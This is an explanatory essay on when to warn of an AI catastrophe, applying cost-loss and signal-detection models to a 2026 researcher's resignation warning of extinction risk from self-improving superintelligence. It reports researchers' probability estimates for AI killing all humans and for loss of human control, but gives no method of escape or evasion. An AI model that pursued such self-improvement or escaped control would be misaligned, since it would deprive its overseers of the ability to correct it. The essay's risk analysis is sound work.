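# When to Warn of an AI Catastrophe: Signal-Detection and Expected-Cost Models of the Warning Threshold

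## The decision to warn and its four possible outcomes

A warning threshold is the probability of catastrophe, or the strength of evidence, above which someone who suspects a danger tells others about it. A low threshold leads to some false alarms, which damage credibility, waste effort and frighten people for nothing, but a high one means that some warnings come too late or never. Radar engineers, psychologists and weather forecasters worked out most of the theory of this trade-off during the twentieth century. People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, now face the same choice with much less experience.

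### The Coxon warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and self-improving AI does the research needed to make itself more capable. His central claim was that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that senior staff who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed this claim at length.

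Coxon was making a forecast, not alleging a particular wrong. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, but never called it fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about the corners a company under pressure would cut later. He also said he had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

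Views of the first post passed 100 million within days. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar message, had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, roughly one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed the difference mainly to timing, because by September most Americans opposed new data centers and the public was receptive to criticism of the industry. He added that repeated exposure can make a claim seem plausible, and that this happens as readily with true claims as with false ones. The size of the audience is therefore not evidence for or against the danger, but it matters to the decision to warn because a warning can avert harm only if people hear it.

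Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied the same night that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Zeteo counted nine AI researchers and executives, including Coxon, who raised the alarm within 72 hours.

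These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's literal claim about what people in the laboratories believe, but weaker evidence that the belief is right. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, made a similar distinction. He held that Coxon could testify to his colleagues' state of mind, but that technical skill gives nobody special knowledge of how machines would annihilate a species. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that the press had overlooked this distinction and assumed that those who make the technology must know best.

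Other critics objected to the act of warning. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, spoke of a "doom loop" (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, found the posts too vague for the public or regulators to act on, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "fomenting fear" that would lead to bad policy. A month later, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) argued that people in the industry had been announcing imminent disaster for years to make their products look powerful, and that the public no longer knew what to believe. Jones considered AI-built bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure serious risks, and feared that talk of extinction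 would make people take them less seriously.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

A decision about whether to warn has four possible outcomes, because the person either warns or stays silent and the danger is either real or not. One of these outcomes is a false alarm, which is what we accuse someone of when we say they cried wolf.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
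| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Silence** | Miss | Correct silence |

In the table, "real" means that the catastrophe will happen if nobody acts. A hit can therefore end without a catastrophe if people hear the warning and prevent it, and such a hit can be hard to tell from a false alarm afterwards.

If AI is on course to kill everyone unless something changes, Coxon's posts were a hit, and the silence of a colleague who shared his fears was a miss. If it is not, the posts were a false alarm and the silence was correct. Both people may have had the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion from it. Their decisions about whether to warn put them in different rows of the table, but the column depends on whether AI is on that course, which neither could choose.

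The outcome is a poor test of the decision. Someone who ignores strong evidence of a danger still ends up with a correct silence if the danger turns out not to be real. Someone who warns on good grounds about a danger that has a one-in-five chance of being real will raise a false alarm four times in five. The decision should be judged by what the person knew at the time and how good or bad each of the four outcomes would have been.

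The four outcomes differ greatly in how much is lost. A correct silence loses nothing. A false alarm makes people spend effort and worry on a danger that did not exist, and they may be slower to listen next time. A hit still requires resources for the response, which may come too late to save everything. A miss loses whatever the catastrophe destroys. Even for human extinction, where that loss is far larger than the other three, the decision to warn also depends on how probable the danger is and how much good the warning would do.

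### Probability, odds and expected cost

A smoke detector makes the reasoning concrete. Take 100,000 nights, spread over many homes, and suppose that a dangerous fire breaks out on 10 of them. The detectors go off on 9 of those 10 nights. They also go off on 891 nights when there is no fire, because of steam, dust or a late slice of toast. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

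The base rate is the probability of the danger before anyone considers the current evidence. Here it is 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. This is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9,999, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not.

Now a parent wakes to the sound of the detector. It has gone off on 900 nights, and there was a fire on 9 of them, so the probability of a fire is now one in a hundred, or odds of 1 to 99. That is about a hundred times higher than before the alarm, but a fire is still very unlikely. This happens whenever the danger is rare, because even a good detector then has many more chances to give a false alarm than a correct one.

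The parent can decide whether to wake the family by comparing the expected cost of each choice, which is its average cost, found by multiplying each possible cost by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that getting everyone out of bed and into the street costs $20 in lost sleep and annoyance, and that sleeping through a fire costs $1 million. (Putting a price on lives is crude, but every decision about safety involves some such comparison, even if it is unstated.) Waking the family costs $20 every time, if everyone then gets out unharmed. If the chance of a fire is 1 in 100, staying in bed has an expected cost of $10,000. The family should therefore get up, even though there will be no fire 99 times in 100.

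If every household follows that rule, the 100,000 nights contain 9 hits, 1 miss, 891 false alarms and 99,099 correct silences. Although 99% of the alarms are false, disabling the detectors would be foolish because it would turn the 9 hits into misses.

The comparison with AI fails in one respect, because fires are common enough for an insurer to look up the base rate, but nobody has a record of earlier civilizations that built superintelligence. A warner therefore has to estimate the probability of catastrophe from arguments and indirect evidence, about which informed people disagree widely.

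### Believing, warning and acting

The parent on the landing judges that there is probably no fire, but that waking the family is still worthwhile. Whether to take a more drastic precaution is a third, separate judgment. Suppose the house has a sprinkler system that would put out any fire but ruin $30,000 worth of floors and furniture. At a probability of one in a hundred, turning it on is not worthwhile, because the expected loss from fire is only $10,000. If the parent then sees smoke under the kitchen door and the probability rises to one half, the expected loss is $500,000, and turning on the sprinklers is worth the damage.

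Much of the argument over Coxon confused these judgments. If Hubinger meant a figure not far above 10%, his estimate implies a nearly 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone within the decade. He also thought the risk from present models was low, NDTV reported, and feared a superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. He still supported the warning. That is consistent, as is the parent's decision to wake people for a fire that is probably not there. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Most passengers would conclude that they should have been told, even though the planes would probably be fine.

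The same article noted that people inside a laboratory can use a figure of 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety alarm. A listener who takes "could" for "will" may accuse the speaker in 2035 of having been wrong. Stating the probability helps, but only with listeners who are used to thinking in probabilities.

This does not mean that every remote possibility deserves a warning. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considered complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but thought that AI-related biological risks and cyberattacks on infrastructure were well worth debating. He accepted that Coxon had acted in good faith. In effect, he placed extinction below the warning threshold and the other dangers above it, which is a coherent position. It conflicts with Hubinger's because they disagree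 about the probability of extinction, though they could agree entirely about how probable a danger must be to justify a warning.

A person can also believe a danger is real and still have little reason to warn of it. If a whole street can see the flames, another shout adds nothing. If nobody can do anything about a danger, a warning spreads fear and saves no one. Forlini's complaint is of this kind, since a person could fully accept Coxon's view of the danger and still doubt the use of posts that named no project to stop and no law to pass. Forlini did see one benefit, which was that Coxon had made it easier for other researchers to speak. Coxon's most direct appeal was to those researchers, and serving employees answered quickly, which suggests that this part of the warning worked.

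People who agreed about the danger differed on whether to take drastic action. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei had just published an essay proposing that laboratories slow their most advanced research, but he specified that this did not mean halting the training of models. Olson (2026) criticized the company's warning in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*.

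The blogger thought that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing and that the real dispute was over who should stay in control. That may be true, but two people who assign the same probability to catastrophe can still disagree about a ban if one of them thinks it would have greater downsides, or would prevent less harm because a less careful competitor would carry on. A high probability of disaster doesn't determine which response is worth its downsides, and a warning doesn't commit anyone to the most drastic one.

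### Where the models come from

Two families of model deal with these choices, and they start from different ends.

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar in the 1940s. A radar operator has to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft or noise, and will sometimes be wrong whatever rule he follows. In 1954 W. Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox published a general mathematical treatment of the problem, and Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the idea to human vision. Until then, psychologists had tended to measure how faint a light people could see by asking them when they saw it. The answers depended both on how well people could tell a light from no light and on how ready they were to say yes when unsure. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. A sentry whose hearing stays the same will challenge fainter noises in wartime than in peacetime, because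 he lowers his threshold when a miss would do more harm.

Expected-cost models draw heavily on weather forecasting. A fruit grower told of a 20% chance of frost can pay to protect the orchard or risk losing the crop, and the right choice depends on how the price of protection compares with the value of the fruit. These models take the probability as given and are used to decide how to act on it. Signal detection theory starts a step earlier, with the evidence and how well it separates real dangers from imaginary ones.

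The charge of crying wolf could concern either the ability to detect a catastrophe or the readiness to warn of one. Jones might mean that people in AI laboratories cannot tell a coming catastrophe from ordinary technical progress, in which case their warnings carry little information wherever they set the threshold. Better evidence would answer that complaint. Or he might mean that they can tell, up to a point, but warn too soon. That complaint is about the threshold, and answering it requires comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a miss.

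## How probable a catastrophe must be before a warning is worth its cost

The cost-loss model, from weather forecasting, is the simplest way to compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a miss. It derives a warning threshold from the cost of acting and the loss that action prevents. A warning about AI may prevent only a small part of the loss, so its threshold must also depend on the share it would prevent.

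### The cost-loss rule

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explained the model with Aesop's fable. They treated the shepherd boy as an honest forecaster who believes there is a wolf with probability p and has to decide whether to shout. If he shouts, the villagers run up the hill at cost C and save the sheep if there is a wolf. If he keeps quiet and there is a wolf, the village loses L.

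| | Wolf | No wolf |
|---|---|---|
| **Boy cries wolf** | C | C |
| **Boy stays silent** | L | 0 |

Crying wolf costs C in either column, so its expected cost is C. Silence costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is pL. The boy should therefore shout when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C/L.

Roulston and Smith estimate C and L using contemporary prices. Six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, so C is $60. Three sheep are worth $200 each, so L is $600. The threshold is therefore 60/600, or 10%. If the boy thinks a wolf is 20% likely, the expected cost of silence is $120, which is more than $60, so he should shout. At 5% it is $30, so he should let the villagers work.

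Like the smoke detector, a boy who follows this rule will give many false alarms. If he is always exactly 10% sure when he shouts, 90% of his warnings will be false. If he is sometimes surer, the figure falls; with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the formula in the paper gives a false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no disaster follows) of 45%. Roulston and Smith call this ratio the false alarm rate. Aesop's villagers gave up after two or three false alarms, which suggested to Roulston and Smith that the villagers had never worked out what a response was worth. Katja Grace similarly reckoned on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that an attack a hundred times worse than an alarm justifies up to 99 false alarms.

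Real businesses also have low thresholds. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects cost-loss ratios from the few studies that have estimated them. The ratio was 3% for raisin growers drying fruit outdoors, 2% to 5% for orchard owners facing frost, 1% to 12% for airlines deciding whether to load extra fuel, and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter.

### From Ångström to Murphy

The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström published a version of the model in 1922, in a paper on the effectiveness of weather warnings, and E. G. Bilham published another in *Nature* the same year. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, both dealt with yes-or-no forecasts of bad weather. Jack Thompson of the US Weather Bureau gave the problem its modern form in 1950, under the name "calculated risk". One of his examples was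 a builder who must decide whether to pour concrete when rain could ruin it. Irving Gringorten derived an equivalent model the same year and used it to argue that the forecaster should supply the probability and leave the decision to the customer.

Thompson (1952) explained why this division of labor matters. A forecaster who says only "frost" or "no frost" must choose a probability above which to say "frost", and the forecasts then suit only customers whose cost-loss ratio is close to that probability. Unless the forecasts are perfect, some customers would do better to ignore them and protect their crops either every night or never.

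In 1966 Allan Murphy showed that a standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts also measures their total value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In 1977 he found that probability forecasts were worth more than yes-or-no forecasts even when the probabilities were somewhat inaccurate, though not when they were very poor. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) still uses the cost-loss model, judging predictions of ice by their potential value at different cost-loss ratios.

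### Warnings that avert part of the loss

The villagers in the priced fable always arrive in time and always save the sheep. Let e be the share of the loss that a warning can be expected to avert. Silence still has an expected cost of pL. A warning now costs C plus whatever loss remains, which is p(1 − e)L on average. The warning is the cheaper choice when

p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which warning and silence have equal expected cost. When e is 1, it equals the ordinary cost-loss ratio.

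Volcanologists already use a rule of this form. Woo (2008) based the criterion for evacuating a town near a volcano on the proportion of evacuees whose lives the order would save. Marzocchi and Woo (2009) applied it to Vesuvius in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*. They estimated that a three-month evacuation costs about €8,000 per person and valued a life at €800,000 or more, so if the eruption would kill everyone who stayed, a probability of 1% would justify leaving. But simulations suggested that the deadly flows of hot gas and rock would cover only 10% to 20% of the surrounding area, and some residents would not leave in time. They therefore set this proportion, e, at about 10%, which raised the threshold from 1% to 10%.

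British flood warnings show how small a measured e can be. *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection* (Tunstall, Tapsell and Fernandez-Bilbao, 2006) analyzed surveys of 341 flooded homes. Only about 21% of the potential damage was to movable property, and only 38% of residents received any warning. Those who had less than eight hours' notice saved 55% of the movable property at risk, and those with longer notice saved 71%. Multiplying these shares gives a saving of about 4.5% of the total potential damage with short notice and 5.75% with long notice.

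Even these figures are probably too high, because people can see a river rising and save some property without a warning. Residents who had no warning saved £1,552 worth of property on average, against £2,373 for those who had one. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit of a warning is arguably only the difference, about a third of what the warned residents saved. Counting only that difference would bring e down to roughly 2%.

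A warning about AI can fail at similar points, and e is the product of three factors:

- the chance that the warning reaches people who could change the outcome;
- the chance that those people act because of it;
- the share of the loss that their action averts.

Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of reaching the relevant officials and executives, they have a 20% chance of acting if reached, and their action would avert 20% of the expected loss. Then e is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.02. Nobody has measured these factors for AI, so the numbers only illustrate how moderate doubts multiply into a small e.

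If the catastrophe costs 1,000 times as much as the warning and the response to it (L = 1,000C), the break-even probability depends on e as follows.

| Share of the loss averted (e) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.002 | 50% |
| Less than 0.001 | None is high enough |

Someone who puts the danger at 3% should therefore warn if the warning is sure to work, since it costs C and saves 30C on average. If the warning has only a 2% chance of working (e = 0.02), it saves 0.6C on average, and silence is better. With the same e and Hubinger's estimate of 10% for the danger, it saves 2C on average and is worth giving.

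The ratio of 1,000 is also an assumption, and for human extinction it may be far too low. If L is a million times C, an e of 0.02 gives a break-even probability of only 0.005%, and if L is unlimited, any probability above zero would justify a warning. A low e is therefore a strong reason not to warn only when L is not too many times larger than C.

### When nobody listens

The effect of a small e also depends on whether C falls with it. In Roulston and Smith's model, people who ignore a warning incur no cost from it. If half the villagers stay at work, the expected benefit and the cost of the shout both halve, so the threshold remains at 10%. Marzocchi and Woo, by contrast, concluded that resistance to evacuation raises the threshold, because their formula counts the cost of leaving for the whole population, including those who stay.

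An AI warning probably has costs of both kinds. A researcher who resigns in order to warn loses a salary whether or not anyone listens, while a pause in development has a cost only if somebody orders one. If half of C in the example with a 5% threshold is the researcher's own sacrifice and half is the expected cost of the response, then halving the chance of being heard reduces e to 0.01 and C to three quarters of its former value. The threshold rises to 7.5%, compared with 10% if C had stayed the same. Someone with little to lose by speaking can therefore warn at a fairly low probability even to a small audience.

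### One more warning among many

The term e measures only the difference that this particular warning makes. By the time Coxon resigned, the public had already heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023.

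Suppose governments have a 30% chance of acting on the existing warnings, and one more warning would raise it to 31%. If action would avert 20% of the loss, the new warning has an e of 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. The threshold in the table for this e is 50%, ten times as high as before. The real increase may be smaller, because adding a signature to a letter also has a lower cost than resigning alone.

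Still, the number of earlier warnings is a poor guide to what the next one will achieve. Coxon's claims were familiar, but within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg noted that researchers often trace cascades of opinion to essentially arbitrary events, such as an algorithm happening to promote an early post. Before posting, a warner can only average over a large chance of being ignored and a small chance of a response on this scale. Remarks by politicians are also far from effective action, so even Coxon's e may turn out to be small.

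Warnings can also be more effective together. If a government would ignore ten resignations but respond to fifty, researchers who each consider only their own resignation will conclude that it adds almost nothing, and all fifty may stay silent. It would be better to compare the cost of a joint statement with the harm it would avert.

Inside knowledge can raise e. Evidence of a specific failure could persuade officials who had dismissed general arguments and help them identify which project to stop. Coxon offered little such evidence. Ian Krietzberg, a Puck News journalist whom Forlini quoted, observed that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company's practices. Forlini thought a more specific warning might already have led to some change.

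Coxon had credibility. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers the suspicion that such warnings are advertising, at least for Anthropic. The flood surveys suggest that who gives a warning may matter less than what it says. Residents saved more when they found a warning very informative, but Tunstall and colleagues found no significant difference between official warnings and those from informal contacts. An insider's standing probably counts for more with AI, because the public can't check what happens inside a laboratory the way a resident can check a flood warning by looking out of the window.

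### Four assumptions behind the rule

The formula C/(eL) assumes that a warning costs the same whether or not the danger is real. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models intelligence alerts, adopts this openly as a simplification. Richardson gave a general rule for the case in which all four outcomes have different costs. If a false alarm costs F, the warning and response cost H when the danger is real, and a correct silence costs nothing, the threshold becomes

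F/(F + eL − H).

With L = 1,000C and e = 0.02, the threshold is 5% when F and H both equal C. Tripling F alone, the cost of a false alarm, raises it to about 14%, while tripling H alone, the cost of responding to a real danger, raises it only to 5.6%. When the danger is improbable, F matters far more than H because a warning is far more likely to be false. Lost credibility adds to F and so raises the threshold. The threshold falls if people can call off the response after learning there is no danger, or if the response is useful anyway, as better security at AI laboratories would be.

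Forecasters often write the same rule as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) uses this form, in which a miss three times as bad as a false alarm gives a threshold of 25%. It agrees with the cost-loss ratio if the cost of a miss is defined as how much worse a miss is than a hit. In the fable, that difference is $540, because the villagers would still have spent $60 on a hit, and the threshold is again 60/(60 + 540), or 10%.

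A second assumption is that all the harms can be measured on one scale. The value of a life in the Vesuvius calculation came from a scheme that offered families €30,000 to move away from the volcano. That is about €8,600 per person to escape a roughly 1% chance of dying in an eruption, or €860,000 per life. Someone else could defend a very different figure. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) calculated break-even probabilities for evacuating parts of Auckland, which stands on a volcanic field. With the same volcanic danger assumed, the break-even probability for a three-month evacuation was about 0.8% if a life was valued at NZ$4.46 million and 2.0% if it was valued at NZ$1.8 million.

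The threshold will be too high if L omits harm to people not yet born, and too low if C omits the fear or badly drafted laws a warning can cause. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) states that its threshold depends on the weights given to rebuilding, deaths and traffic delays. Any threshold for AI should carry the same qualification.

Richardson described a way to use the method with utility instead of money. Utility is a number for how much someone prefers one outcome to another, with the best outcome scored 1 and the worst 0. The person imagines a gamble between those two outcomes and says what chance of the worst would make the gamble just as bad as paying for protection. In the simple model, that chance is the threshold. Risk-averse people will name a lower figure than C/L, because they would rather pay a known cost than gamble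 on a disaster. But this procedure only reveals a preference the person already has, so it can't settle an argument between people who weigh extinction and economic loss differently.

The rule also treats warning as all or nothing, when a researcher can raise a concern privately, publish an estimate or campaign for a ban. Marzocchi and Woo pointed out that cheap preparations, such as putting emergency services on alert, are justified at probabilities too low for an evacuation. Suppose that a private memo costs a tenth as much as a public campaign and averts 0.5% of the loss, while the campaign averts 2%. With L still 1,000 times the cost of the campaign, the memo is worth writing if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. The campaign is better than silence above 5%, but better than the memo only above 6%, because the extra loss it is expected to avert must exceed its extra cost. A milder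 option therefore lowers the threshold for giving any warning and can raise the threshold for giving the strongest one.

Finally, the rule assumes that today's warning does not affect later ones. The threshold should be higher if false alarms make people less likely to respond next time, and lower if one warning makes it easier for others to speak, as Coxon's may have done.

Later dangers matter in another way when the loss can happen only once. Wilks described a two-day version of the model in which a loss on the first day leaves nothing to protect on the second. In the fable, if the chance of a wolf is the same each day and all the sheep are at stake, a village that saves its flock on Monday must pay another $60 to protect it on Tuesday. Saving the flock on Monday is therefore worth $540 instead of $600, which raises Monday's threshold from 10% to about 11%.

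The adjustment is small for sheep but could be large for AI, where a successful warning may only postpone the danger. Suppose a warning leads to a pause that prevents a catastrophe in 2030 but leaves an even chance of the same catastrophe later. Apart from the value of the years gained, the warning averts about half as much harm as it seems to, which doubles the break-even probability.

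## How strong the evidence must be: the signal-detection model

The break-even probability is useful only to someone who has a probability to compare with it. A researcher at an AI laboratory instead has evidence such as test results, odd incidents and colleagues' worries. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how strong this evidence must be to justify a warning, and how often someone who follows the best possible rule will still be wrong.

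### Two overlapping distributions

*Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) explains signal-detection theory with a medical test. Each patient gets a score, such as the concentration of an enzyme in the blood. Sick patients tend to score higher than healthy ones, but scores vary enough within each group that the two distributions overlap. The doctor chooses a cut-off and diagnoses the disease in everyone who scores above it.

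In their example, healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sick patients' scores have the same spread around a mean of 2. The test separates the two groups equally well wherever the cut-off is set, but the cut-off changes how many errors of each kind it makes. A cut-off of 1 catches 84% of the sick and wrongly diagnoses 16% of the healthy. Raising it to 2.5 reduces the wrong diagnoses to about 1% but catches only 31% of the sick. Lowering it to −0.5 catches 99% of the sick but wrongly diagnoses 69% of the healthy.

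The hit rate is the share of sick patients who test positive, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy patients who test positive. The false alarm rate differs from the false alarm ratio, which was 99% for the smoke detector. The detector's false alarm rate was only 0.9%, because it gave 891 false alarms in 99,990 nights without a fire.

Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. In the medical example it is 2. If d′ is 0, the distributions coincide and the score carries no information. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions to act, gives the standard formula for estimating it:

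d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The smoke detector's hit rate of 90% gives 1.28 and its false alarm rate of 0.9% gives −2.37, so its d′ is about 3.65.

Few real detectors are that good. Scurich, John and Burns's *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* lists published values of 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying a face, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 1.5 for forecasts of rain in Chicago and 2.0 for a blood test for prostate cancer. Values of 3 or more are rare.

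A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. It runs from the bottom left, where the cut-off is so high that nobody ever warns, to the top right, where it is so low that everybody always warns. A worthless test produces a straight diagonal between those corners, because its hit rate equals its false alarm rate at every cut-off. The better the test, the more the curve bows toward the top left. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 50% for a worthless test and 92% when d′ is 2.

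### Better evidence or a different cut-off

Changing the cut-off moves a warner along one curve, while better evidence moves the warner to a higher curve. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, used this difference to interpret 31 years of American warnings. The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance rose from about a quarter in 1986 to about two thirds in the early 2000s. Part of the rise came from a higher d′, which Brooks and Correia attribute mostly to a new radar system in the early 1990s. In the late 1990s, hits and false alarms rose together while d′ stayed the same, which means that forecasters had become more willing to warn.

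In 2012 the share began to fall, and it soon settled at about half. False alarms fell too, and d′ hardly changed. Brooks and Correia concluded that forecasters had raised their threshold, apparently in response to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of 2011, one of which devastated Joplin, Missouri. The forecasters would have seemed worse at their job to someone who looked only at the hits, and better to someone who looked only at the false alarms. Similarly, if AI researchers gave fewer false alarms after being criticized for them, that alone would not show that they had become better at recognizing danger.

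Brooks and Correia could not say whether the new threshold was an improvement, because they knew of no work that estimated the costs of the two kinds of error. The ROC curve shows the available combinations of hits and false alarms, but choosing among them also requires the costs of both errors and a base rate.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Let π be the base rate, with C, L and e as before. Each hit averts eL at a cost of C, and each false alarm wastes C. Compared with never warning, a cut-off therefore saves on average

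π × hit rate × (eL − C) − (1 − π) × false alarm rate × C.

Now suppose the warner lowers the cut-off slightly, so that evidence just below the old one also triggers a warning. Call the probability of getting that borderline evidence a if the danger is real and b if it is not. The extra hits save πa(eL − C), and the extra false alarms waste (1 − π)bC. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger than the waste, which means as long as

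a/b > ((1 − π)/π) × C/(eL − C).

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. The best cut-off is where the two sides are equal, and the warner should warn whenever the evidence is stronger than that.

This is the break-even probability in another form. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A break-even probability of C/(eL) corresponds to odds of C/(eL − C). Requiring the new odds to exceed these and dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the formula above.

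Suppose the base rate is 1% and a warning before a real catastrophe would avert losses of 20 times its cost, so eL = 20C. The break-even probability is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The base rate gives odds of 1 to 99, so the evidence must multiply the odds by more than 99/19, or about 5.2. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability to about 9% and justifies a warning, while a ratio of 2 raises it only to about 2%.

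The base rate can matter as much as the costs. Kaivanto and Steel calculated the best cut-offs for a tuberculosis test with a d′ of 1, using a published estimate that put the cost of a false alarm at 1/400 of the benefit of a hit. In the United States, where they took 5 people in 10,000 to have the disease, the best cut-off gives a false alarm rate of less than 2% but catches fewer than 14% of cases. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where they took 87 in 10,000 to have it, the best cut-off there catches 96% of cases but gives a false alarm rate of 78%. Informed people disagree greatly about π for AI, so they will also disagree about the cut-off even if they agree about every cost.

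### What better evidence is worth

The table shows how the best cut-off performs when the base rate is 1% and both distributions are normal with equal spread. The last column gives the average saving compared with never warning.

| Loss averted by a warning (eL) | d′ | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of warnings that are real | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000C | 1 | 99.8% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 9.01C |
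| 1,000C | 3 | 98.8% | 23% | 4.1% | 9.64C |
| 20C | 1 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 0.008C |
| 20C | 3 | 83% | 2.0% | 29% | 0.138C |

When eL is 1,000C, the break-even probability is 0.1%, which is below the base rate, so the warner should warn unless the evidence is reassuring. Silence is justified only if the evidence is at least about ten times more probable without danger than with it, and evidence with a d′ of 1 is seldom that reassuring. The alarm goes off in 96.5% of the cases without danger, and hearing it raises the probability of catastrophe only from 1% to 1.03%. Warning every time without looking at the evidence would save 9.00C, and using the evidence adds only about 0.01C to that.

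The smoke detector works the same way. At the assumed prices, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means an expected loss of $100 a night, while getting everyone into the street costs only $20. Without a detector, the family ought to spend every night outside. The detector's silence lowers the probability of a fire to about 1 in 99,000, which makes it reasonable to stay in bed.

With a d′ of 3, the absence of a warning becomes informative about AI too. The false alarm rate drops from 96.5% to 23%, while the hit rate barely falls. Still, only about 4% of warnings are correct, because the danger is rare and a miss is so harmful that the cut-off stays low.

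Better evidence makes a larger proportional difference when eL is 20C. With a d′ of 1, the best cut-off misses seven dangers in eight and captures only about 4% of what a perfect detector would save. With a d′ of 3, the best cut-off captures 72%. Better evidence can also be worth more than a better cut-off. If a warner with a d′ of 3 uses the midpoint between the two distributions instead of the best cut-off, the false alarm rate more than triples, to 6.7%. The average saving is still 0.11C, more than 13 times what the best cut-off saves with a d′ of 1.

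The threshold still matters. Scurich and colleagues calculated the cost of misplacing it when both kinds of error are equally costly and the two kinds of case equally common. If each error costs 1, ignoring the evidence costs an average of 0.50 per case. The best threshold reduces this to 0.31 with a d′ of 1 and to 0.07 with a d′ of 3. A badly placed threshold can therefore add more to the cost when the evidence is good. Scurich and colleagues also found that costs rise more steeply around the best threshold when d′ is high. Better evidence also takes money and sometimes time to gather, and a warner may not have the time.

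### Barnett's fire alarm

Peter Barnett applied the same model to large-scale risks in a post on the online forum LessWrong. He considers how much smoke should set off a building's sprinklers, and suggests that the same reasoning applies to less tangible measures, such as how readily a virus spreads or how many warships are gathering in a disputed sea. His formula for the best threshold is the one derived above, with e equal to 1.

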